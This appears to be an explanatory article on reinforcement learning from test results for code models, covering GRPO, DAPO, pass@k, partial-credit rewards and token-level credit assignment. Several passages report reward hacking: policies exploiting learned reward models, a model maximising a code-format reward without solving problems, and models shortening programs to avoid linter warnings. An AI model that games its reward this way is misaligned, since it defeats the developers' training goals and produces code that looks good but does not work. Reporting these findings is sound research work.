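# Reinforcement learning from test results for code-generating language models, compared with supervised fine-tuning

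## Two ways to train a model that writes code

A code-generating language model is a neural network that takes a description of a programming task and produces a program to carry it out. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of code and prose. Developers then train it further to make it better at solving stated problems, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce example solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), they let the model write its own attempts, run them, and make the successful ones more likely. Many developers use both methods, one after the other, which makes it hard to tell what RL adds and what kind of training data it needs to add anything.

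### Imitating a reference solution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a program, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole program is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

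SFT needs a problem description $D$ and a reference solution with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, write the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, D)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. This is the negative log-probability of the reference solution. A reference token to which the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. At probability 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6.

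What a user wants, though, is a program that works, and that is a different target. Consider a small problem that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used to illustrate their test set: add up the odd numbers that sit at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. A reference solution might look like this:

```python
def odd_at_even(nums):
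    total = 0
    for i in range(0, len(nums), 2):
        if nums[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += nums[i]
    return total
```

Another programmer might replace the whole body with `return sum(x for x in nums[::2] if x % 2 == 1)`. Both versions return 12 for the list `[5, 8, 7, 1]` and the correct answer for every other list of whole numbers, but the one-liner differs from the reference at its first token.

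Now go back to the loop and change the `0` in `range(0, ...)` to a `1`. The program still matches the reference in all but one character, and it now adds up the wrong positions, returning 1 instead of 12. Or put one extra space in front of `return`, and Python won't run the file at all. (Le and colleagues make the same point about stray white space.)

The loss doesn't distinguish between these situations. Suppose a model is evenly split between opening with the loop and opening with the one-liner, and makes no mistakes after that. The split adds 0.69 to its loss. Suppose another model always writes the loop but is evenly split between `0` and `1` inside `range`. That split also adds 0.69, even though half of the second model's programs are wrong and all of the first model's programs work.

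SFT can still be useful, since a model that put nearly all its probability on correct reference solutions would write correct programs. But how closely a program matches a reference is only loosely related to whether it works. Chen and colleagues scored samples from their Codex model with BLEU, a measure of textual overlap with a reference, and found that the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped substantially. This evidence is indirect because BLEU isn't the SFT loss, but both measure similarity to a reference rather than whether the program works. Le and colleagues add a second problem. During SFT the model always continues from the reference's tokens, while in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can lead to situations that the examples never covered.

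### Rewarding attempts that work

Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024) explain how RL terms apply to language models in *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*. The language model is the *policy*, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Choosing a token is an *action*. One complete answer sampled during training is a *rollout*. The *reward* is a number, usually assigned only after the rollout is finished, and training changes the weights to raise the average reward.

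A *verifiable reward* is one that a program computes without a human or learned judge. For code, that normally means running the generated code against tests. The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which applied the method to mathematics and to instructions with checkable constraints. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned 0. *Tulu 3* left code for later work, but the method applies directly to code as well, and *DéjàQ* (2026) gives a test suite as the standard example of a verifier for code.

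With a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the loop and the one-liner above both get 1, and the version with the wrong digit gets 0. This reward therefore separates the two working versions from the broken one, which the SFT loss did not do.

However, the reward is only as reliable as the tests. For example, the program `return sum(nums[::2])` omits the required check that the numbers are odd. It still returns the correct 12 for `[5, 8, 7, 1]` and the correct 9 for `[3, 3, 3, 3, 3]`. A third test, `[30, 13, 24, 321]`, exposes the mistake, where the answer should be 0 but the program returns 54. With only the first two tests, this program would be a *false positive*, a wrong program that the tests accept. A *false negative* is a correct program that the tests reject, for example because of a badly chosen time limit.

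### Who writes the examples for SFT

"SFT" refers to quite different procedures, depending on whether the example answers come from people, a stronger model, or the model itself.

Human solutions are plentiful for some problems. Le and colleagues count about 23 correct programs per problem in APPS, a set of 10,000 Python problems from coding websites. Training on answers from a stronger model is called *distillation*, and those answers usually include the stronger model's written reasoning as well as its final code. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce training answers for several smaller models, which it released alongside *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

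*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT) samples many answers from the model itself, discards those that fail the check, and runs SFT on the rest. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a study of school mathematics. They sampled 100 solutions per question from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, kept the distinct correct ones, and trained the original pre-trained model on these together with the human-written solutions. Accuracy was 41.7%, compared with 35.9% using the human solutions alone. A 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing, because it produced more correct solutions than the smaller model but fewer distinct ones, about 2.8 per question compared with 5.3, which added less new material to the training data.

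Yuan and colleagues also pooled correct solutions from several models, some of them larger, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 49.3%. This is already partly distillation. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) goes further and applies the name RFT to answers sampled from a teacher such as GPT-4. The narrow sense, which covers only the model's own answers, is more useful because it distinguishes training on those answers from training on another model's, and the two can have very different effects.

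When someone reports that RL beat SFT, it matters a great deal where the SFT answers came from. If people wrote them, the two training runs differ both in who wrote the programs and in whether anyone ran them. If the comparison is with RFT, both runs use the model's own programs and the tests. The remaining differences are that RL can also learn from failures and that it keeps drawing new samples as the model changes. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, isolated the effect of new samples, again in mathematics. They compared ordinary RFT, which samples from a frozen copy of the model, with an "online" version that samples from the current model. The two were about level early in training, but the online version pulled clearly ahead later. So at least some of the improvement credited to RL may come from fresh samples alone.

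### Counting solved problems

The usual score for a code model is *pass@k*: the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests, averaged over problems. Estimating it by drawing exactly $k$ programs per problem gives noisy results. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ programs that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

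The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ programs in which every program fails. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 programs, and 21 of them include only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, here 0.3. Using 0.3 as $p$ in the simpler formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.83 for pass@5. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased and too low on average. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), for example, still uses their own estimator.

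The choice of $k$ changes what the score measures. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. At pass@100, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores almost 100%. Real models fall somewhere in between. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

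A handful of benchmarks recur in this research:

- HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote by hand to keep out problems with solutions already online, has 164 Python functions to complete, with 7.7 tests each on average.
- MBPP contains 974 short, basic Python tasks with three tests each.
- LiveCodeBench, as Wang and colleagues describe it, keeps gathering new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, so that testers can use problems newer than a model's training data.
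- CodeContests is a collection of competition problems that DeepMind assembled for AlphaCode, its competitive-programming system.
- Codeforces problem sets are selections that researchers make from that site's archive, where most problems carry a difficulty rating.
- VerilogEval asks for circuit modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware, and checks their behaviour in simulation.
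- RTLLM asks for circuit designs from descriptions in ordinary English and checks them with a testbench, a program that drives a simulated circuit with inputs and checks its outputs.

HumanEval no longer separates strong models well. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a large survey, reports that scores have risen from single digits to over 95%. The benchmark's original tests also let some incorrect programs pass. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended the benchmark with 80 times as many tests, nearly every model's score fell, with pass@1 dropping by as much as 19.3%.

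### From CodeRL to DeepSeek-R1

Le and colleagues, at Salesforce, published an early and influential attempt to train a general-purpose code model on test results in July 2022. Their reward had four levels: +1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the test outcome and spread the reward over individual tokens. (Wang and colleagues list CodeRL among the methods that use PPO, an algorithm described below. The CodeRL paper itself describes an older and simpler one, REINFORCE, with a critic added.)

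Le and colleagues first gave each model up to ten rounds of SFT on APPS and then compared ways of continuing. These are the pass@1 scores on the 5,000 APPS test problems:

| Further training | CodeT5 (770 million parameters) | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 1.12% |
| More SFT | 1.50% | 1.10% |
| RL only | 1.64% | 1.18% |
| SFT and RL together | 2.20% | 1.44% |

More SFT lowered the training loss but made CodeT5 worse at the test problems, which Le and colleagues attributed to overfitting. RL alone also made CodeT5 worse. Only the combination of SFT and RL helped both models, and with it CodeT5 solved only about ten more problems out of 5,000. This is thin evidence, but it is reasonable to start by expecting RL to work as a supplement to SFT, with small and uneven gains.

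Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the four-level reward and switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They worried that a single score at the end of a program was too little to learn from, so they also rewarded structural similarity to a reference program. This brings back some of the imitation that test rewards were supposed to replace. Other PPO-based methods followed, and *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) still used the same four reward levels two years after CodeRL.

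PPO uses a lot of compute and memory because it normally trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. In February 2024, Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes that network. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It is the best-known algorithm for training on verifiable rewards, but Shao and colleagues first used it for mathematics with a learned reward model.

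In June 2024 DeepSeek released a code model trained with GRPO, again without using raw test results as the reward. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) explains that some problems had too few tests for full coverage, which made pass-or-fail results noisy. The company instead trained a reward model on those results, and it clearly did better than the raw signal on DeepSeek's in-house LeetCode problems. Seven months later, for *DeepSeek-R1*, the company scored contest code directly against predefined test cases, reasoning that policies learn to exploit learned reward models over long training runs. It also trained one version, R1-Zero, with no SFT stage.

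The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. Tests that check too little let wrong programs through, and a learned judge can be fooled. Which problem does more harm depends on how good the tests are and how long the training runs.

After R1, research moved quickly towards RL. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* dates the shift to 2025, and by January 2026 *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, a paper on the game of Go, described GRPO as "a widely used RL method".

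### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers have studied what RL adds to SFT in several ways, none of them conclusive. Theory can show what each objective rewards and when the two should lead to the same model, but only under assumptions that a real training run may not meet. The most direct test is to train the same starting model on the same problems with each method. Most of these experiments use small models, and their results can depend on who wrote the SFT answers.

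Stage-by-stage ablations measure a model before and after its RL stage, so they can show that the stage helped, but not whether spending the same computing budget on more or better SFT would have helped as much. Reports of large training runs provide results at a scale that few academic groups can afford, but usually from one run with no control. Sampling studies compare pass@k at small and large $k$, which helps to distinguish a model that has learned to solve new problems from one that solves the old ones more reliably. Experiments that change the training problems or the tests while holding the algorithm fixed give the most direct evidence about how hard the problems should be for the model and how many wrong programs the tests can accept before the reward is no longer worth learning from.

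## From a test run to a weight update

A training step starts with a batch of problems. The policy writes several programs for each one, test software runs and scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the better-scoring programs become more likely. The next step repeats this with new problems and a slightly changed policy.

### Running the programs

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) describe a small version of this loop in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, on 311 MBPP problems. The model writes four programs per problem. Their software extracts the Python code from each response and runs it in a *sandbox*, a separate, isolated process, with limits of 10 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. These precautions matter because nobody has read the code before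 it runs, and a rollout can loop forever or delete files. The limits also affect which programs count as correct. These are loose enough for a brute-force solution to an MBPP problem to pass, whereas contest organisers often set a time limit to rule out brute force.

Each test then compares the program's answer with the expected one. In MBPP a test is a line such as `assert odd_at_even([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12`, which raises an error if the function returns anything else. Contest tests usually give the program some text as input and compare what it prints with the expected output.

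Running the tests at scale takes a lot of computation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained on 7,436 contest problems with an average of 104 tests each. At each step they sampled ten programs for each of 32 problems, so even with one attempt per rollout, a step can involve about 33,000 test runs. The software can stop testing a program at the first failure if the reward depends only on whether the program passes every test, but it has to run all the tests if the reward is based on the fraction passed.

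### From rewards to advantages

Start with the simplest reward, 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a problem and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. GRPO gives rollout $i$ the advantage

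$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of $G$ rollouts. Each passing program gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing program gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages add up to zero.

On an easier problem, a pass counts for less and a failure counts for more. If six of the eight programs had passed, each pass would have received only +0.58 and each failure −1.73, because the rarer result gets a stronger push.

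Every token in a program receives that program's advantage. At the start of an update, GRPO raises or lowers the log-probability of each token in proportion to it. SFT also works by raising the log-probabilities of tokens, so this step looks much like SFT on the model's own programs, with a weight of +1.73 on the ones that passed and −0.58 on the ones that failed. (RFT would use weights of 1 and 0.)

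### The full objective

GRPO adds two brakes to this basic push. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, write out the quantity that GRPO maximises. In slightly simpler notation, it is the average of a score $S_i$ for each rollout:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right]$$

$$S_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, k_{i,t}\Big)$$

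The symbols mean the following:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems and over the groups of rollouts that the policy samples for them.
- $T_i$ is the length of the $i$-th rollout in tokens, and $t$ counts through those tokens.
- $r_{i,t}$ is the *probability ratio*, $p^{\text{new}}_{i,t} / p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$. Here $p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ is the probability that the policy gave to the token when it wrote the rollout, and $p^{\text{new}}_{i,t}$ is the probability under the weights $\theta$ as the update changes them. Both take the problem and the rollout so far as given.
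- $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range. The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit.
- $k_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference model, usually the model from which RL started.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of this KL penalty.

Clipping has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch of rollouts, because all ratios equal 1. It starts to matter when the trainer makes more updates from the same batch. For example, Yu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems and made 16 updates before sampling again. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a token's probability in a successful rollout no longer increases the objective once the ratio reaches 1.2, and lowering it in a failed rollout no longer does so once the ratio falls to 0.8. The next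 batch resets the ratios to 1, so clipping slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move.

The upper limit affects rare tokens more than common ones. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops further increases. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. They saw the rollouts in some groups become nearly identical early in training, so they raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8.

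The KL estimate for a token is $k = x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. The estimate is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, 0.31 when the reference model's is twice the policy's, and 0.19 when it is half.

This penalty discourages drift but doesn't prevent it. Batjargal and Tomuro compared plain GRPO with a version that also ran SFT on recycled rollouts, mostly examples of repairing failed programs. After five rounds the KL divergence was 0.002 with plain GRPO and 0.082 with recycling, even though the recycling run had the stronger penalty. The HumanEval score fell from 79.6% to 77.1% with recycling. With plain GRPO it peaked at 81.6% in round four and returned to 79.6% in round five. One more round of recycling raised the pass rate on the training problems to its highest level, but HumanEval barely moved. These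 were single runs, and two points on HumanEval is about three problems, but the higher KL divergence was a warning sign that would have been missed by looking only at the training pass rate.

### Groups with nothing to learn from

If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The tests have run and the group has taught the policy nothing. (Strictly, the KL penalty still acts on it, pulling the policy back towards the reference model.)

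How often this happens depends on how hard the problem is for the current policy. Let $p$ be the probability that a single rollout passes. The chance that all $G$ pass is $p^G$ and the chance that all $G$ fail is $(1-p)^G$, provided that the rollouts are independent samples. The chance of an informative group is what remains:

$$P(\text{informative}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate $p$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
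|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.50 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 56% | 96% |

Larger groups help when the pass rate is near 0 or 1, but they require much more compute. At a pass rate of 0.01, going from 8 rollouts per group to 64 takes eight times as much compute and still leaves more than half of the groups with no learning signal.

A model's average score is a poor predictor of how many groups will be informative. The two imaginary models described earlier both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the one that solves every problem half the time gets an informative group almost every time, while the one that always solves the same half of the problems gets none. Real models can be close to the second. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with an all-or-nothing reward, typically between 60% and 70% of its groups were uniform, even with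 ten rollouts in each. One way to get fewer uniform groups is to choose training problems of suitable difficulty.

Another option is to keep sampling. Batjargal and Tomuro start with four programs per problem and draw up to four more if all the rewards are the same. DAPO's *dynamic sampling* instead discards groups whose rewards are all the same and draws new problems until the batch is full. The discarded groups carried no signal from passes and failures, so none is lost. Replacing them keeps the number of useful groups per update constant, whereas in ordinary GRPO that number shrinks as the policy solves more problems on every attempt.

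Yu and colleagues tested their changes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding them one at a time. The scores are for AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
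| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling gave the largest single improvement, and the extra sampling hardly changed the total training time because the model needed fewer updates. But it was added last, on top of the other changes, so the table can't show what it would have done alone. The results also come from mathematics problems. Uniform groups cause the same problem in code, but each discarded group also wastes a set of test runs.

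### Partial credit

A finer reward also makes groups with identical scores less common. Eight wrong programs will rarely fail in exactly the same way, so a reward that distinguishes between failures gives GRPO different scores to compare.

The simplest partial-credit reward is the fraction of tests passed. Others add tiers for code that gets as far as running. Le and colleagues' four levels for CodeRL already separated programs that don't compile from those that crash and those that give wrong answers. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) is more generous, giving 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything at all, and up to a further 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed. The tiers are meant to give the model credit for achieving whatever it currently fails to do. Batjargal and Tomuro combine the two approaches by subtracting a penalty for syntax errors, crashes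 and timeouts from the fraction of tests passed.

This can go wrong, for example, with the function that adds up odd numbers at even positions. The table uses the three earlier tests, whose expected answers are 12, 9 and 0. Each program is assumed to print its result.

| Program | Tests passed | All or nothing | Fraction | *SecureCodeRL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct loop | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
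| Leaves out the check for odd numbers | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| `return 0` | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Correct loop, but starting from position 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Extra space, does not parse | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of partial credit rank `return 0`, which makes no attempt at the problem, above a loop that is one character away from correct. Suppose four rollouts return 0 and four use the loop with the wrong starting position. An all-or-nothing reward would give all eight the same score, and the policy would learn nothing. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, `return 0` gets a positive advantage and the loop a negative one, so the update moves the policy away from a solution. A correct program in the group would still get the largest advantage, so the danger is greatest on hard problems, where correct programs are rare and partial credit seems most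 useful.

Rewards for well-formed code have a different weakness, which is that the model can max them out without solving anything. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared several rewards on diffusion language models, which refine a whole program over several passes instead of writing it token by token. One of these models, DiffuCoder, had such trouble with the training problems that its test reward stayed near zero throughout, while a reward for putting code in the right format soon approached its maximum. Their scores count a problem as solved only if three separate samples all pass:

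| Reward used to train DiffuCoder | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Code in the right format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Valid syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Score from Pylint, a program that looks for likely mistakes without running the code | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |

Rewarding valid syntax alone gave half the LiveCodeBench score of rewarding tests. Rewarding Pylint's score did better than rewarding tests on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on two, and Ouyang and colleagues found less consistent benefits on a second model. The test reward was nearly always zero here, and a model can learn more from a weak signal that varies between rollouts than from a good one that rarely does. These results therefore don't show that checking style is better than checking answers.

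Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, found a more direct example of a model exploiting a style reward. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B, with rewards based on tests, on warnings from the code checker Ruff, or on both. Training on Ruff's warnings alone pushed the models towards shorter programs, which had fewer warnings but weren't reliably more correct. This makes sense, since the easiest way to avoid warnings is to write less code. Adding the tests reduced the problem. The combined reward gave the best result, raising pass@1 on MBPP by up to 13 percentage points, though this is closer to an upper limit for this setup than a typical result.

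All-or-nothing rewards are also most likely to be too rare when the model is small. *Scheduled Partial Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models* argues this for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and proposes starting training with all-or-nothing rewards and introducing partial credit later.

Partial credit may change little for a model that already solves a fair share of its problems. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewarding the fraction of tests passed with an all-or-nothing reward, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Partial credit led to faster progress early on. By the end of training, it gave slightly higher pass@1 but lower pass@k for larger k. The two rewards led to almost the same set of solved training problems, with only 97 tasks differing.

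### Weighting the tests

Most tests are easy, which may partly explain these modest results. Wang and colleagues took Qwen3-8B before any RL and measured what share of its programs passed each test in TACO, a collection of contest problems. For 53% of the problems, more than nine in ten of the tests had a pass rate above 80%. A program can therefore earn most of the credit without handling the difficult cases.

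The paper illustrates this with a problem that has 100 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 95%, and 10 hard ones, each with a pass rate of 20%. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. A passes a larger fraction of the tests, 0.82 to B's 0.50. Giving harder tests more weight can still leave A ahead, because there are so many easy tests. If a test with pass rate $\rho$ has weight $e^{-2\rho}$, an easy test counts for 0.15 and a hard one for 0.67, and A scores 13.5 to B's 10.85.

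Their method, VeRPO, also divides each weight by the approximate number of tests with a similar pass rate, so the combined weight of the 100 easy tests no longer grows with their number. A now gets 0.14 and B gets 0.41. VeRPO adds this partial-credit advantage to a second advantage based on whether the program passes every test.

Tests that every rollout passes add the same amount to every reward and to the group's mean, so they cancel out no matter how many there are. Easy tests cause trouble when most rollouts pass them but some fail, because many small differences in reward can outweigh progress on the hard cases.

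The main experiments gave Qwen3-8B up to four attempts at each problem, with the test results shown after each attempt. These are the pass@1 scores for different rewards:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| All tests or nothing (ordinary GRPO) | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Fraction of tests only | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Harder tests weighted more, only | 30.28 | 35.23 |
| VeRPO's test weights only | 31.14 | 37.62 |
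| All or nothing, less for slower solutions | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| The same, plus fraction of tests | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| The same, plus VeRPO's test weights | 33.07 | 40.44 |

Used alone, the raw fraction did worse than all-or-nothing reward on both benchmarks, even though it produced far fewer uniform groups. Having more groups to learn from doesn't help if their rewards are misleading. The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 8.83 points on Codeforces, but not all of that gain came from partial credit. A version without partial credit, which only reduced the reward for solutions that took more attempts, gained about 3 points. Adding the raw fraction to that version gained about 1 more, and replacing the fraction with VeRPO's weights gained nearly 5 more.

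Codeforces was also the benchmark most favourable to the method. Across six benchmarks, the average gain over ordinary GRPO was 3.12 points when the model had several attempts, but only 1.26 when it had a single attempt in both training and testing. However, the method adds less than 0.02% to the training time.

### Dropping the standard deviation, the length and the KL term

Researchers have also questioned parts of the GRPO formula, including the division by the standard deviation. If one program in eight passes, the division gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures −0.38. In an evenly split group, a pass gets +1 and a failure gets −1. The rare result therefore gets a larger advantage, but the average size of an advantage across the group is smaller, at 0.66 compared with 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the division as a bias that gives very easy and very hard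 problems larger advantages than evenly balanced ones, which is true only of the rare result in such groups.

The division biases GRPO by changing what it maximises. Without it, and ignoring clipping and the other terms, the average update follows the gradient of the pass rate $p$. In large groups, the division multiplies this gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.05 or 0.95. This factor is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out, so standard GRPO in effect maximises that function instead of $p$. Raising a problem's pass rate from 0 to 10% then counts about three times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%.

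Whether this division is a flaw depends on what the policy should learn. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats it as a flaw and removes it in a variant called Dr. GRPO. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues that the division helps because it adapts the update size to each problem, and reports more stable training on artificial tasks and school mathematics. The measured differences are small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and the standard version scored 52.6% in one. For code, putting the division back into VeRPO lowered its Codeforces score from 40.44 to 38.05.

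Dr. GRPO also divides by a constant instead of $T_i$, the length of the rollout. Dividing by $T_i$ penalizes each token less in a long failed answer than in a short one. With an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 for a failed answer of 100 tokens and 0.00058 for one of 1,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that this partly explains why R1-Zero's answers kept getting longer during training, which many people had taken as a sign of better reasoning. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which is the "equal weight for every token" in its results.

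Both DAPO and VeRPO drop the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that a model has to diverge far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning, so penalising that divergence makes little sense. Neither paper tested the effect of removing the penalty on its own, and the drift that Batjargal and Tomuro measured is a reason to keep tracking the KL divergence even without penalising it.

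### Finding the part that failed

Even with these changes, each program still gets a single score. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a function that should find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. For `[1, 3, 3, 5]` the answer is 3, but the model's program returns 4 because it compares numbers with `>=` instead of `>`. The rest of the program is correct, but GRPO gives every token the same negative advantage, including those in the loops and the return statement.

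Comparing rollouts can partly solve this. Suppose eight programs are identical up to that comparison, and the two that use `>` pass while the six that use `>=` fail. The updates to the tokens before the comparison cancel exactly, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 up to rounding, and the update at the comparison correctly favors `>`. However, real rollouts differ in dozens of ways, most of them unrelated to the failure, and the effects of those unrelated differences average out only over many groups.

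In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) attach each code-checker warning to the tokens that caused it, but spread the test results evenly over the program because a failed test doesn't show which line is wrong. With PPO, their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP. They didn't compare it with a version trained without the token-level rewards, so those rewards may have contributed little to the gain.

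Kumar and colleagues' method, EGCA, tries to locate the logical mistakes as well. It needs a correct reference solution for every problem, and works as follows:

1. A second language model, the debugger, lists structural features of the reference, such as the data structures it uses, and the software adds these to the prompt so that the rollouts will resemble the reference.
2. The policy writes 16 programs and the software runs them. If a program has a syntax error or crashes, its whole advantage goes to the place where the error occurred.
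3. If a program runs, has a similar structure to the reference and still fails a test, the software runs both programs on the failing input and records the values of their variables along the way.
4. The debugger uses these records to find the earliest point where the two programs diverge. The tokens there receive the whole advantage, and the rest of the program receives none.
5. Programs that pass, or that differ too much from the reference to compare, get the usual even spread.

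In the `>=` example, the programs first diverge when the loop compares the two 3s, so the penalty falls on the comparison. The method only redistributes an advantage within a program, so a group in which every program scores the same remains uninformative.

About 35% of rollouts were of the kind that step 4 handles. Starting from a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, Kumar and colleagues report these pass@1 scores:

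| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.6 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| EGCA, advantage at a random point in the program | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| EGCA, advantage at the last divergence | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| EGCA, advantage at the earliest divergence | 82.1 | 68.9 |

Training took 18% longer than with GRPO. The comparison with a random point suggests that the gain comes from finding the right place, not just from concentrating the advantage somewhere. Still, 3.1 points on HumanEval is about five problems.

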